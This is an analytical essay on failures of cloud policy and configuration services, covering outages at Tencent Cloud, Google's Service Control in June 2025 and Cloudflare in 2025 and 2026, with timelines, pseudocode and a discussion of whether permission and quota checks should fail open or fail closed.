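The first repair failed because reinstalling the old version did not remove the data that the new version had already written. Engineers took 24 minutes to reach that point and another ten to find the bad data, but most regions recovered within three minutes of its repair. A rollback plan for a policy service therefore has to cover its data as well as its code, and engineers need to know which records the new version changed.

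According to an unofficial account that Feng considered reliable, new code could not handle an empty entry in the configuration, and the API processes crashed when they read one. If so, the fault closely resembled the one in June 2025, when a blank field crashed Google's Service Control. Tencent's published explanation, as Feng gives it, mentions faulty data but no empty entry.

Feng also objected to Tencent's description of the problem as one of "forward compatibility", which means that old programs can read data from newer ones. In the failure Tencent described, a new program mishandled old data. Testing only whether the old version can read the new version's output would miss that fault. Engineers need to test both directions, because both versions run side by side during a gradual upgrade, and a team that tests only whether the new version can read old data might find that it can't roll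 back safely.

Deng reports in *Tencent Cloud issues detailed report on service breakdown* that the outage affected at least 1,957 customers, and that Tencent maintained that services already running were unharmed. Yet users that day reported trouble with text recognition and verification codes. Customers' programs call these services through the API each time they need them, so the distinction between control plane and data plane offered little protection to their users.

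*What Caused the 87‑Minute Tencent Cloud API Outage*, by Open Source Linux, reported that Tencent had promised to release changes by cluster, zone and region, stop harmful changes automatically and build an alternative route for API requests. Tencent also planned to make its status page less dependent on the API. By March 2025 it offered customers a test that cuts their programs off from the API layer, so they could see what would break in an outage.

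### When recovery needs the thing that is down

Shanghai took 40 minutes longer to recover than Tencent's other regions because of a circular dependency. The API service ran on a container platform, which decides which machines run which programs and starts them. The platform needed the API service to make those decisions, so it could not restart the service after the rollback, and engineers had to start it by hand.

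Such a loop does no harm while both systems are running. An ordinary upgrade will not reveal it if engineers restart a few servers at a time, because the remaining servers still answer the platform's requests. The loop appears only when every copy stops at once. Engineers can test for it by shutting down an entire trial region and restarting it without outside help.

Tencent could send Shanghai's traffic to regions that had already recovered. If the loop had blocked recovery everywhere, Tencent would have had no healthy region to use. Feng repeated a rumour, and warned that it was only that, that the Alibaba outage involved a loop of that kind. According to the rumour, the permission system kept its list of blocked users in the file storage service, which needed the permission system's approval to return the list.

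Circular dependencies are hard to remove because they build up gradually as teams reuse one another's services. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, spent four years untangling those in its own platform. The work produced six new platform services and removed hundreds of risks that the company considered critical.

Recovery can also stall without a true loop. In October 2025, AWS engineers identified the DNS fault at 00:38, but some of their internal tools did not work again until 01:15, after temporary fixes. After DynamoDB returned at 02:25, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew a short-term lease on each one before it could start new virtual machines there. There were so many servers that leases expired before the system finished renewing them. It queued the failed renewals for retry and stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this metastable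 failure. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines from 04:14, and by 05:28 the leases were in place. AWS later promised to test this recovery process regularly and to limit new work according to the length of the queue.

### Why a local copy does not stop a wrong policy

AWS falls back on its regional copies, and Microsoft on its saved sign-ins, when the main service doesn't respond. These backups don help when the service returns a wrong answer, because that answer arrives on time and in the right format and so doesn't trigger the fallback.

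During the October 2025 outage, AWS's support service moved to another region as planned. It was designed to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid information instead. The support service acted on this information and locked out legitimate customers until 02:40. Cloudflare (2023) reported a similar failure that occurred on 30 October 2023, when a misconfigured deployment tool caused its data store to return a standard "unauthorized" reply. Programs interpret this reply to mean that the caller lacks permission, and they cannot tell from it that the store is faulty.

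Distributing a faulty policy can also do more harm than losing the central service. If administrators change 0.1% of a platform's permissions each day, a region that loses the central service for six hours will have outdated information about roughly 0.025% of them. If the central service stays up but sends out an allow-list that lacks 40% of the valid keys, every region will refuse those keys as soon as it receives the list, and adding more regional copies would not prevent this.

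Faster copying helps when regions lose contact with the policy service, because each region's copy is more recent. It also spreads a wrong policy sooner, which leaves engineers less time to react. If 30 regions each fetched a new list once an hour at evenly spaced times, a mistake that engineers caught within ten minutes would reach about five of them. But on that schedule, a revoked stolen key could keep working in some regions for almost an hour.

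A region could instead accept new lists immediately and keep the previous one as a last known good version, but it would need a rule for when to restore it. A crash is an obvious signal, but an incomplete allow-list doesn't cause one, so the region would also have to monitor for other signs, such as a jump in refusals from 1% to 40% just after a new list arrives. An attacker might try to exploit this rule by sending a flood of bad requests to make the region restore an old list on which a revoked key still worked.

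Microsoft's backup sign-in, which combines old approvals with recent revocations, suggests a partial answer. A region that went back to yesterday's allow-list could likewise apply every explicit revocation made since then to keep the stolen key blocked. This would fail if the original mistake was itself an explicit revocation of valid keys.

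## June 2025: Google's Service Control outage

On 12 June 2025, a quota policy with blank fields reached every regional copy of Google Cloud's policy records within seconds. The policy crashed Service Control, the program that checks requests against those records, in all regions. Requests to more than 70 Google Cloud products and ten Google Workspace products, including Gmail and Drive, returned errors. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* named OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the companies affected. Google published its full incident report the next day.

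### A fault that lay unused for two weeks

Google had added the faulty code to Service Control on 29 May, as part of a feature that made additional quota checks. Engineers released the new version region by region and saw no problems, because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change and no such change occurred during the rollout. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) compared such code to a land mine. If nothing triggers it in the first region, engineers go on to deploy it in all the others.

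The code lacked two ordinary protections, handling for missing values and a feature flag. It did have an off switch, and Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, thought the team had probably relied on it for safety. Congdon believed Google already expected feature flags on critical programs, which would make the omission a lapse by one team or person. Hochstein was more cautious, because Google listed what the engineers had left out but did not explain why their choices seemed reasonable at the time.

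At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, the policy with blank fields entered the Spanner tables that Service Control reads. In a preliminary report, Google (2025) called it an invalid automated quota update. The full report does not identify the person or program that wrote the policy, or explain why the fields were blank. After the outage, Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy changes, so people could evidently write such policies too.

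When Service Control read the blank fields, it hit a null pointer. A pointer holds the address of some data in the computer's memory, and a null pointer is an address that leads nowhere, which programmers use to represent a missing value. If a program follows one without checking, it normally crashes. Google did not publish the code, but in simplified form the fault was probably something like this:

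```
to check a request against a policy:
    policy = read the policy from the regional table
    limit = policy.quota.limit      # quota is blank, so the program crashes
    allow the request if usage + amount <= limit
```

A safer version examines each policy when it arrives and keeps the old one if the new one is incomplete:

```
when a new version of a policy arrives:
    if new.quota is blank or new.quota.limit is blank:
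        keep the saved version and alert an engineer
    else:
        saved[policy name] = new

to check a request against a policy:
    policy = saved[policy name]
    if there is no saved version:
        skip this quota check and alert an engineer
    else:
        allow the request if usage + amount <= policy.quota.limit
```

The program has to store the saved versions on disk to keep them across restarts. Skipping the check would be unsafe for a permission. The safer version also catches only the mistakes its programmers thought of, so a policy with a limit of 10 instead of 10,000 would pass.

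### Why one policy stopped everyone's requests

A server running Service Control handles requests from many customers in the same program, so a crash caused by one policy interrupts all of them. Suppose a server receives 1,000 requests a second, and only one in 20,000 involves the faulty policy. The server crashes after about 20 seconds on average, and if it takes 40 seconds to restart, it works only a third of the time. Google did not say how often its servers processed the faulty policy, but repeated crashes and restarts would fit its description of customers' access problems as intermittent.

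Google's rule that services should ignore errors from quota checks did not help, because the crash stopped permission checks as well.

### Forty minutes to switch off the check

The table counts minutes from the policy change. The times up to 11:25 are approximate.

| Pacific time | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | 0 | The faulty policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash |
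| 10:47 | 2 | Google's reliability engineers were investigating |
| 10:55 | 10 | They had found the cause and were preparing the off switch |
| 11:10 | 25 | The off switch was ready |
| 11:25 | 40 | The off switch was in place everywhere, and smaller regions began to recover |
| 11:46 | 61 | Google posted its first public notice |
| 12:48 | 123 | All regions except us-central1, in Iowa, had recovered |
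| 13:49 | 184 | The main incident ended, according to the preliminary report |
| 18:18 | 453 | The last affected product recovered |

The engineers found the cause in less than half the time they had needed in December 2020, when a quota cut disabled Google's sign-in system. But they then took about 30 minutes to apply the fix, even though the programmers had built the off switch in advance. In 2020, they had switched off quota enforcement everywhere 19 minutes after identifying the cause.

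Google did not explain why the switch took 15 minutes to prepare and another 15 to reach every region. Congdon suggested that the team may have expected it to act faster. BTW Media's *One policy every region* pointed out that engineers had to distribute the switch through systems that the outage had impaired. If that caused the delay, a practice run would have revealed it only in a test region where Service Control was already crashing.

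### The surge in us-central1

Switching off the faulty check stopped the crashes, but in some of the larger regions many copies of Service Control then restarted together, and all of them needed the same Spanner table. In us-central1 they overloaded it. Service Control did not spread out its attempts with random, increasing delays.

Google's engineers limited how many copies of Service Control could start at once and sent some traffic to multi-region databases. Fewer running copies could serve fewer customers, but if all the copies had kept trying to start together, the database table might have stayed overloaded and none of them could have worked properly. The overload outlasted the fault that triggered it, as in a metastable failure, although Google published no load figures that would confirm a feedback loop.

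Service Control took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully in us-central1, but Google did not say when that period began. Recovery would have come at 13:25 if it began with the policy change, or at 14:05 if it began when the rollout of the off switch was complete, as ITPro interpreted it. Cloudflare's timeline fits 13:25 better because the outside storage Cloudflare used began to recover at 13:23, although the company did not name the region. If 13:25 is right, about three-quarters of the outage in us-central1 came after the off switch was in place.

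Hochstein noted that this kind of fault is hard to test for because a system behaves differently during recovery than in normal operation. A useful test would have to stop and restart a whole trial region, as would a test for the circular dependency in Tencent's Shanghai region.

### Three hours or seven and a half

The published durations range from less than three hours to more than seven because they measure different things.

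| Duration | Period (Pacific time) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Probably 10:45 to 13:25 | Recovery of Service Control in us-central1 |
| 2 hours 54 minutes | Not given | The incident as recorded for Google's permission system, IAM |
| 3 hours | 10:49 to 13:49 | The main incident across Google's products |
| 5 hours 2 minutes | 10:58 to 16:00 | All Workspace products, including AppSheet |
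| 7 hours 27 minutes | 10:51 to 18:18 | All products, including Vertex AI Online Prediction |

The figure for IAM comes from Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Identity and Access Management*. The longest duration comes from Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), which collects all of Google's public updates on the outage. Three hours is the best single figure for how long the policy service failed, but the disruption lasted much longer for some customers.

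Gmail, Drive and most other Workspace products were back by 12:48, while AppSheet, a tool for building applications, took until 16:00. Dataflow, which processes data in large batches, finished clearing its backlog of jobs at 17:10. Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, was still short of capacity in one European and one Asian region after Google fixed the errors elsewhere.

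Some effects lasted after the last product had recovered. Google's security service collects customers' logs so that customers can look for attacks. On the service's forum, Google's community manager matthewnichols (2025) warned in *Google Cloud services experiencing issues impacting GCS products* that customers might have to resend the data from 10:51 to 13:45. Until they did, they could have missed an attack that took place during the outage.

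### What the outage looked like from outside

ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, sent test requests to applications that use Google Cloud and reported the results in *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Spotify steadily returned 401 errors but showed no login screens. Fitbit returned a mix of timeouts and 503 errors (service unavailable), while identical requests from some other places succeeded. ThousandEyes concluded that login still worked but authorization had failed, meaning Google's systems could establish who users were but not what they were allowed to do.

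This fits Google's account, but the error codes are weak evidence for it. Under web standards, 401 means a request lacks valid credentials, and 403 usually means permission was refused. Applications also choose their own codes when a service behind them fails. ThousandEyes suggested that some Service Control servers had survived and interpreted the blank fields as a refusal, but Google reported only crashes. The absence of login screens is better evidence, because it suggests Spotify's users stayed signed in. In Google's December 2020 outage, by contrast, the service that confirms users' identities failed.

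ThousandEyes also found that services failed at different times, which it attributed partly to the faulty policy spreading at different speeds. Cached results of permission checks are a more likely explanation, since Google reported that the policy was copied within seconds. A service that received many repeated requests could have relied on cached results and failed later. According to Google, the main incident began at 10:49 and the Workspace problems at 10:58, 4 and 13 minutes after the policy change.

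Existing virtual machines and data streams kept working, according to Google's preliminary report. Customers whose machines had to fetch private files could still have trouble, as some Alibaba Cloud customers did in 2023. BTW Media noted that many recovery plans rely on the provider's API to create machines or redirect traffic. Customers who had set up spare capacity in advance were better placed than those who planned to create it in an emergency.

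### Cloudflare's logins fail too

Cloudflare, which protects websites and company networks, had an outage at the same time. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) traces it to Workers KV, a data store that holds settings and identity information for many Cloudflare products. Workers KV keeps temporary copies of data at Cloudflare's sites around the world, but its central store relied on an outside cloud provider. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and most of the successful ones were for data already saved at a local site.

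The outage most directly affected Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can open their internal applications. Every login that depended on a user's identity failed. Cloudflare had designed Access to fail closed if it could not fetch the company's policy or the user's identity, because letting everyone in would defeat its purpose. Programs that used service tokens or certificates could still log in, and so could users whose companies admitted them by network address.

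Access is also a policy service, so one policy service's failure had stopped another. Blank fields in a Google quota policy could have locked employees out of their own company's applications, even if the company had never bought anything from Google.

Only some of Cloudflare's emergency controls worked. Companies that route employees' traffic through its WARP software have an override that disconnects devices in an emergency, but the override depended on Workers KV and failed with it. Cloudflare was able to use the off switches for Turnstile, which checks that a website visitor is human, to skip calls to the failed systems and let visitors proceed. While the switches were on, however, an attacker could have reused a proof of being human, because Turnstile could not check whether it had already been redeemed.

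The outage also affected Cloudflare's content delivery network, even though it did not depend directly on Workers KV. Devices that had lost their connection sent many more registration requests, which added to the load in several locations. Automatic systems moved website traffic to nearby locations, but not all of it moved as planned. Visitors served from São Paulo, Philadelphia, Atlanta and Raleigh could see delays or errors.

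Hartman and Desai wrote that the outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, although their timeline covers 2 hours and 36 minutes. Cloudflare's engineers spent part of that time preparing to move critical data to their own storage in case the provider did not recover.

Cloudflare's Workers KV originally stored everything with two outside providers, according to Robinson and Trautmann in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*. Keeping the two copies consistent was difficult, and one provider often had problems. Earlier in 2025, Cloudflare temporarily dropped to a single provider while it built its own storage. The company knew this increased the risk but judged that the simpler system was worth it.

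After the outage, the engineers could not simply return to the old arrangement, because they had removed its infrastructure and the code no longer worked properly. They built a second store on Cloudflare's own databases and introduced it in stages:

1. They sent new data to both stores, but continued to answer requests from the old one.
2. They copied the existing data across, after which they could switch to the new store by hand within minutes.
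3. They began to use both stores at once for some of Cloudflare's internal services, and compared the answers.
4. They extended this to other internal services and to customers.

At the third stage, Cloudflare found that a program could write a value and then read back the old one, so it briefly reversed the change and fixed the fault. Workers KV now sends each request to both stores and can work if either fails. Robinson and Trautmann's account is good evidence that Cloudflare repaired the weakness exposed in June. The second store does not protect against a faulty setting, because Workers KV would write the same setting to both.

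### An hour without a public notice

Google did not post its first notice until 11:46, about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled the system behind its public status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud. ITPro reported that customers noticed the problem and posted about it well before Google did. Ventrata told its customers about a Google Cloud problem at 11:27, 19 minutes before Google's notice, and soon found that the outage was disrupting online orders and payments.

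Congdon suspected that institutional caution had contributed to the delay, along with the broken status page. Someone has to decide that a worldwide outage is real and authorise a statement about it. Congdon was also surprised that Google had no easier way to publish a notice through a separate channel.

After its sign-in failure in December 2020, Google promised better tools for informing customers, but any changes it made did not keep the status page working in June 2025.

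### Which remedies would have stopped the outage

In its full report, Google promised seven remedies. The table lists them beside the steps of the failure and puts the two about communication in one row.

| Step in the failure | Promised remedy | Likely effect on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Code that could not handle a blank field passed its tests | Better automatic code analysis and tests of error handling | No outage, if the tests included blank fields |
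| The code was active everywhere | Feature flags for all changes to critical programs, switched off by default | A smaller outage or none, depending on when engineers enabled the flag |
| The policy reached every region in seconds | An audit of globally copied data, and gradual copying | An outage in the first region only |
| One failed check stopped all the others | Separate modules that fail open | Most requests continue |
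| Restarting copies overloaded the database | Random and growing delays between attempts | Faster recovery in us-central1 |
| Google and its customers lost their sources of information | Better communication, and monitoring that works when Google Cloud does not | The same outage, but earlier warning |

Copying policies gradually is probably the most valuable of these remedies, because it does not require programmers to foresee the fault. Service Control crashed almost immediately, and engineers knew the cause within ten minutes. If the policy had stayed in one region for the first 15 minutes, they could probably have stopped it there. Congdon also considered gradual copying the most important. It is less useful against faults that take longer to appear, such as the false usage figure that did no harm until a grace period ended in December 2020.

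Hochstein asked what new problems gradual copying might cause, since regions would temporarily apply different policies. A customer whose quota had just increased might have a request accepted in one region and refused in another. BTW Media suggested that Google could still copy a new policy everywhere at once but leave it inactive until each region had tested it. Regions would still apply different policies during activation, but each would already have the data it needed and could check it without affecting customers.

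A crashed program cannot return "allow", so failing open requires either running a new check in a module separate from the rest of Service Control or having callers proceed without an answer. If the check had run separately, the faulty policy could have reached every region and left only one quota temporarily unenforced.

Google's list of promised fixes does not include rejecting incomplete policies before they enter the database, which would have stopped the failure earlier than any measure except better tests. Google came closer in the preliminary report, promising that invalid data would no longer make the platform fail. It also did not promise to make its off switches faster, although the one used in this outage took 30 of the first 40 minutes.

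### Would a feature flag have caught it?

Google stated that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. Hochstein questioned this because the code had been in production for two weeks without any sign of trouble.

Whether a feature flag would have limited the outage depends on when engineers enabled it. If they had enabled it region by region in early June, before the faulty policy existed, every region would have looked healthy, and the policy would still have crashed all of them on 12 June. If the flag had been on in only three of 40 regions when the policy arrived, only those three would have crashed. If engineers had written the policy first and then enabled the flag for Google's internal projects, they would have found the fault before it affected any customer. A flag protects against this kind of fault only if engineers enable it after the relevant data exists, or supply test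 data that includes mistakes.

A faulty change to a flag can spread as quickly as a faulty change to any other setting. This had happened at Google less than four weeks earlier, on 19 May, when a change that got past its safety checks disabled a flag in Compute Engine, its virtual machine service. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) reports that many Spot machines, which Google can shut down whenever it needs the capacity, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog slowed the creation and deletion of all types of machine in two US regions, and at the peak the slowest operations took hours. Machines already running were unaffected.

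Monitoring alerted engineers to the May fault after 45 minutes, but they did not begin reversing the change until more than seven hours after the fault began. The reversal took 26 minutes. Service Control's crashes were easier to diagnose because they began everywhere within seconds of one policy change, whereas the May backlog grew gradually. Google published its analysis on 27 May and paused further flag changes in the affected system while it audited the safety checks. On 29 May, it released the new quota code without a flag.

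### A blank field that caused no crash

Better error handling would have prevented the Service Control crash, but a program can also do harm by filling in a missing value. In May 2024, Google's automation deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's staff had set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. The system filled the field with a default fixed term of one year, which nobody involved knew about, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

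UniSuper received no warning, because Google's system sent one only if a customer had requested the deletion. Recovery took several days of continuous work and depended on third-party backup software and on backups in Google's storage service, which the deletion had not affected. Google retired the internal tool, checked every other private cloud of that type for the same problem and corrected the behaviour that scheduled the deletion.

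The UniSuper mistake affected one customer, whereas the June 2025 policy affected the whole platform. But the 2025 crash alerted engineers within two minutes, while the UniSuper mistake stayed hidden for a year because the software accepted the blank field. A careless repair to Service Control could have created a similar problem. Treating a blank limit as zero would make the program refuse every request under that policy, and treating it as "no limit" would stop it enforcing the quota, possibly without anyone noticing. The program can avoid guessing what a blank means by rejecting the new policy and keeping the old one.

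### Evidence that Google completed the repairs

Google has published little to show whether it finished the work it promised. Its June 2025 list has no deadlines and does not mark any item as complete. BTW Media later argued that Google should prove it had done the work.

Google published such details after a power failure disrupted its London region in October 2026. Its incident report gives a completion date or a deadline for most of the data centre repairs. For example, engineers corrected the faulty generator controls by 26 October and expected to check similar sites by 15 November. The report lists improvements to cloud software without dates, so outsiders can follow the electrical repairs more easily than the kind of work Google promised after the Service Control outage.

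Google's incident lists for IAM show two later incidents, neither of them a repeat of the Service Control failure. The first was a regional outage on 18 July 2025, which Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) attributes to someone disconnecting the wrong network switch during a hardware replacement. The second was a regional network problem in August 2026. It is the only IAM incident in Google Cloud's *History of incidents reported by product* as it stood in September 2026, but that list goes back only to February 2026.

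Even if the record of outages were complete, 15 months without a repeat would be weak evidence that Google's repairs worked. If outages like this happened once every five years on average, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in that time, even if Google had repaired nothing.

The evidence about Google's communication is clearer, and it is unfavourable. During the August 2026 network problem, customers in the us-west1 region, in Oregon, began to see errors at 08:00. Google Cloud's *We are investigating an issue where customers may experience timeouts, service degradations* (2026) shows that the first public notice came at 09:44 and gave the start as 08:40. In the London power failure two months later, Google created its public incident record 2 hours and 35 minutes after customers lost service. Its list of repairs again included faster notification, this time through a system that would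 automatically turn internal alerts into public messages.

Both delays were longer than the one in June 2025, though the comparison is imperfect because a regional problem attracts less attention than a worldwide one. Neither outage tested whether Google's status page could now survive a Service Control failure. But Google had promised to inform customers as soon as possible, and more than a year later it was still taking well over an hour to publish a first notice.

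## July to December 2025: failing open, and new outages at Cloudflare and Azure

After the June outage, Google promised to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that one broken check would no longer block every request. Engineers disagreed about the promise, because Service Control also decides who may read a customer's files. By the end of December, faulty rules, or the loss of the systems behind them, had stopped legitimate work in two more outages at Cloudflare and three at Microsoft.

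### What a wrong answer costs

Orosz argued in *Why reliability is hard at scale* (2025) that failing open would have reduced the impact of Google's outage. Congdon also thought failing open was wise for a service that so much depends on, provided that engineers think each case through. The choice is easy for quotas, because wrongly allowing a request does far less harm than wrongly refusing one.

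The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the share of requests that a working check would refuse, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing one and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing one. Failing open does less harm if:

*q* × *A* < (1 − *q*) × *R*

If a check normally refuses one request in 1,000, failing open is better unless a wrong approval does at least 999 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Allowing a few extra API calls does far less harm than that, but letting a stranger copy a payroll database might do that much.

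The share *q* also rises once attackers learn that the check is off, because they send more of the requests it would have refused. If *q* reaches 10%, the break-even ratio falls from 999 to 9. Failing open gives attackers a reason to overload the permission service, because the overload lets them in. If the service failed closed, they could only cause an outage.

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant in a discussion of Google's report asked whether failing open would be a security risk for a service that checks authorization. A commenter who claimed to work at Google Cloud wanted all quota checks to fail open, but did not propose this for permissions. Another, who claimed to have worked on a related team, doubted that Google's plan would work, saying that most Google Cloud APIs sit behind a proxy that calls Service Control before it forwards a request. If that is right, separate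 modules won't help when all of Service Control is down unless Google also changes the proxy.

The participants also disagreed about how much careful error handling would have helped. One thought the outage would have been the same if the program had recognised the faulty policy and refused requests under it. Another expected that only the customers under that policy would have been affected. The answer depends on how many requests the policy covered, which Google did not publish.

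### Between open and closed

BTW Media wanted Google to choose the fallback separately for each kind of check, according to the check's purpose, the age of the saved information and whether anyone can undo the action. A platform that followed this advice might arrive at rules like these:

| Request | Harm from a wrong approval | Fallback when the check fails | Limit on the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
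| Ordinary API call, quota unknown | Some extra load | Allow it | A cap for each customer, counted locally |
| New virtual machines, quota unknown | Lost capacity, unpaid bills | Use the last known limit | A lower cap, with bills corrected later |
| Reading a private file | Disclosure that nobody can undo | Reuse a recent approval for the same user and file | Minutes or hours |
| Giving someone a new role | Lasting access for an intruder | Refuse | No exception |

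Such rules are useful only if the software isolates the checks from one another. In June, a crash in a quota check also stopped the permission checks. BTW Media therefore recommended tests that feed in blank, outdated and corrupted policies and confirm that engineers can bypass one module without bypassing unrelated safeguards. These tests are hard to write because, as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, the rules for a failure are deep inside error-handling code, and engineers often cannot recreate the conditions that trigger it.

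Reusing the last valid decision, as Microsoft's backup sign-in does, avoids giving everyone the same answer. But it cannot help with the many new requests administrators make during an outage.

An exception also needs an end date, so that it expires unless somebody renews it and cannot become permanent through neglect. After Cloudflare's outage of 18 November, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had improvised ways around it, including who had approved emergency network changes and whether anyone planned to undo them or they had become permanent.

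A limit that is too short, however, causes a second outage when the saved approvals run out. Microsoft's March 2021 outage lasted almost 14 and a half hours, so a 12-hour limit would have expired before it ended, while a 24-hour limit would have covered it.

### 18 November 2025: a list that was too long

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program), and customers use the scores to decide which requests to allow. The machine learning model that produces the scores reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because bot operators change their methods quickly.

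In its report on the November outage, Cloudflare (2025) describes how the file came to stop much of its traffic:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began a gradual change to permissions in the database that produces the file. The change let database users see details of underlying tables that they could already read indirectly.
2. The program that builds the file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without stating which database it meant. It now received the same columns from two databases, and the file more than doubled in size.
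3. The proxy, the program through which visitors' requests pass, reserved memory for at most 200 features. The new file exceeded the limit.
4. The newest version of the proxy did not handle the resulting error. It crashed and returned server errors to visitors.

The numbers are not quite consistent, because Cloudflare was using about 60 features and twice that is still well under 200. The file may have contained more features than the model was using, or more copies of each, but the report does not include this detail.

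The limit was a reasonable safeguard against running out of memory, but the proxy's reaction when the new file exceeded it caused the harm. The proxy could have ignored the new file and kept the old one, just as a more carefully designed Service Control could have kept its old policy in June.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to the new one, and the two failed differently. The old proxy in a sense failed open, since it kept processing requests without usable scores, but it gave every request a score of zero. Customers with rules against bots then turned away large numbers of real visitors, because their rules treated zero as a bot's score. Customers whose rules ignored the scores noticed nothing. A separate value for "no score" would have let each customer decide in advance how to handle requests without one.

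The gradual database change gave no protection, because the file it affected went to the whole network at once. It also made the fault harder to recognise, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. If engineers had updated a fifth of the database, about one file in five would have been bad, and each bad file would have affected the whole network until a good one replaced it. Cloudflare's traffic therefore repeatedly failed and recovered until every part of the database was producing bad files.

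Engineers took this pattern for an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran outside the company's network, coincidentally went down too.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | The first errors appeared in customers' traffic |
| 11:32 | Engineers began to investigate, starting with the data store Workers KV |
| 13:05 | They moved Workers KV and the login product Access to an older proxy |
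| 13:37 | They were confident that the bot file was the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stopped producing new files and tested an earlier one |
| 14:30 | They had sent the earlier file to the whole network, and most traffic recovered |
| 14:40 to 15:30 | A backlog of logins and retries overloaded the customer dashboard |
| 17:06 | The last services recovered |

Engineers finally fixed the problem by restoring the last known good file by hand. An automatic fallback could have done the same within minutes, even if nobody knew why the new file was faulty.

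Access failed closed again, as it had in June when Workers KV lost its external storage. Until 13:05, most people who tried to log in to their company's applications got an error page, but those already logged in could keep working. Access failed because it depended on the proxy, which a filter for unwanted web traffic had stopped.

Many customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to route their traffic elsewhere, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which was down as well.

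Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. It promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as those from customers, review how each part of the proxy fails, and build more network-wide off switches.

### 5 December 2025: the off switch causes the outage

Seventeen days later, one of Cloudflare's existing off switches took down websites that accounted for 28% of its web traffic. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers. The firewall holds the body of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. Engineers were gradually releasing a change that raised the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

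During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool was not needed at the time and had no effect on customers, so they switched it off using a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage, according to its report on this second outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

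The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which tells the firewall to run a second set of rules. Cloudflare had used its off switch on misbehaving rules several times before, but never on a rule of this type. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule. It then tried to collect the results, with code that did roughly this:

```
if rule.action is "execute":
    rule.execute.results = results of the second set of rules
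```

A skipped rule had no "execute" record in which to store results, so the program failed. The bug had been in the code for years. Nearly every request returned an error for sites that were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules.

The new proxy, which had crashed in November, handled the skipped rule correctly. It is written in Rust, which requires programmers to handle missing values explicitly, and this prevented the December error. But Rust also lets programmers handle a possible error by stopping the program, as they had done in the code that crashed in November.

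Cloudflare's engineers followed their standard procedure, releasing the change they considered risky in stages and the one they considered harmless everywhere at once. Using an off switch puts the program into a state that engineers may never have tested, but this risk is easy to miss because the switch seems only to remove something.

In the Hacker News discussion in June, one critic complained that Google's off switch should have worked within a minute. A commenter from Google Cloud replied that the company makes even emergency changes fairly slowly, so as not to turn a 40-minute outage into a four-hour one. Cloudflare's switch took about a minute to reach the whole network, which spread the fault quickly but also helped with the repair. Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50 UTC, three minutes after the change. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic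 was back a minute later.

If Cloudflare had sent the change to 1% of its servers and waited five minutes, it would probably have been warned when about 0.3% of its traffic was failing. Five minutes may be too long to wait in an emergency, but switching off a test tool was not urgent.

### Code Orange: Fail Small

On 19 December, Cloudflare made resilience work its top priority under a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the rapid spread of configuration changes as the common factor in the two outages. Cloudflare released new programs in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but its configuration system, Quicksilver, delivered a setting to 90% of servers within seconds. The company now thought this speed was useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

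Cloudflare planned to roll out configuration changes in stages, as it did with programs, and to reverse them automatically if measurements worsened. Teams would decide how each product should behave when something it relied on failed. Engineers would also get better emergency access, because in both outages Cloudflare's own security systems had blocked them from the tools they needed.

The plan also gave the length of the November outage as about two hours and ten minutes. The timeline in Cloudflare's first report shows just over three hours between the first errors and the recovery of most traffic.

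Before the programme was complete, one of its changes caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Staff had been removing unwanted prefixes by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote software to do it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the software requested prefixes marked "pending_delete" but left the value of that setting empty. The system receiving the request ignored the empty setting and returned every prefix, and the software began deleting them all.

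The software accepted the empty value instead of crashing, as happened with the blank field that led to the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud. The deletions continued for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped them. By then the program had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes, making the services behind them unreachable.

The program removed about 22 prefixes a minute. A rule that halted it after it had removed 1% of prefixes in an hour would have stopped it in about two minutes. Cloudflare later promised a similar safeguard.

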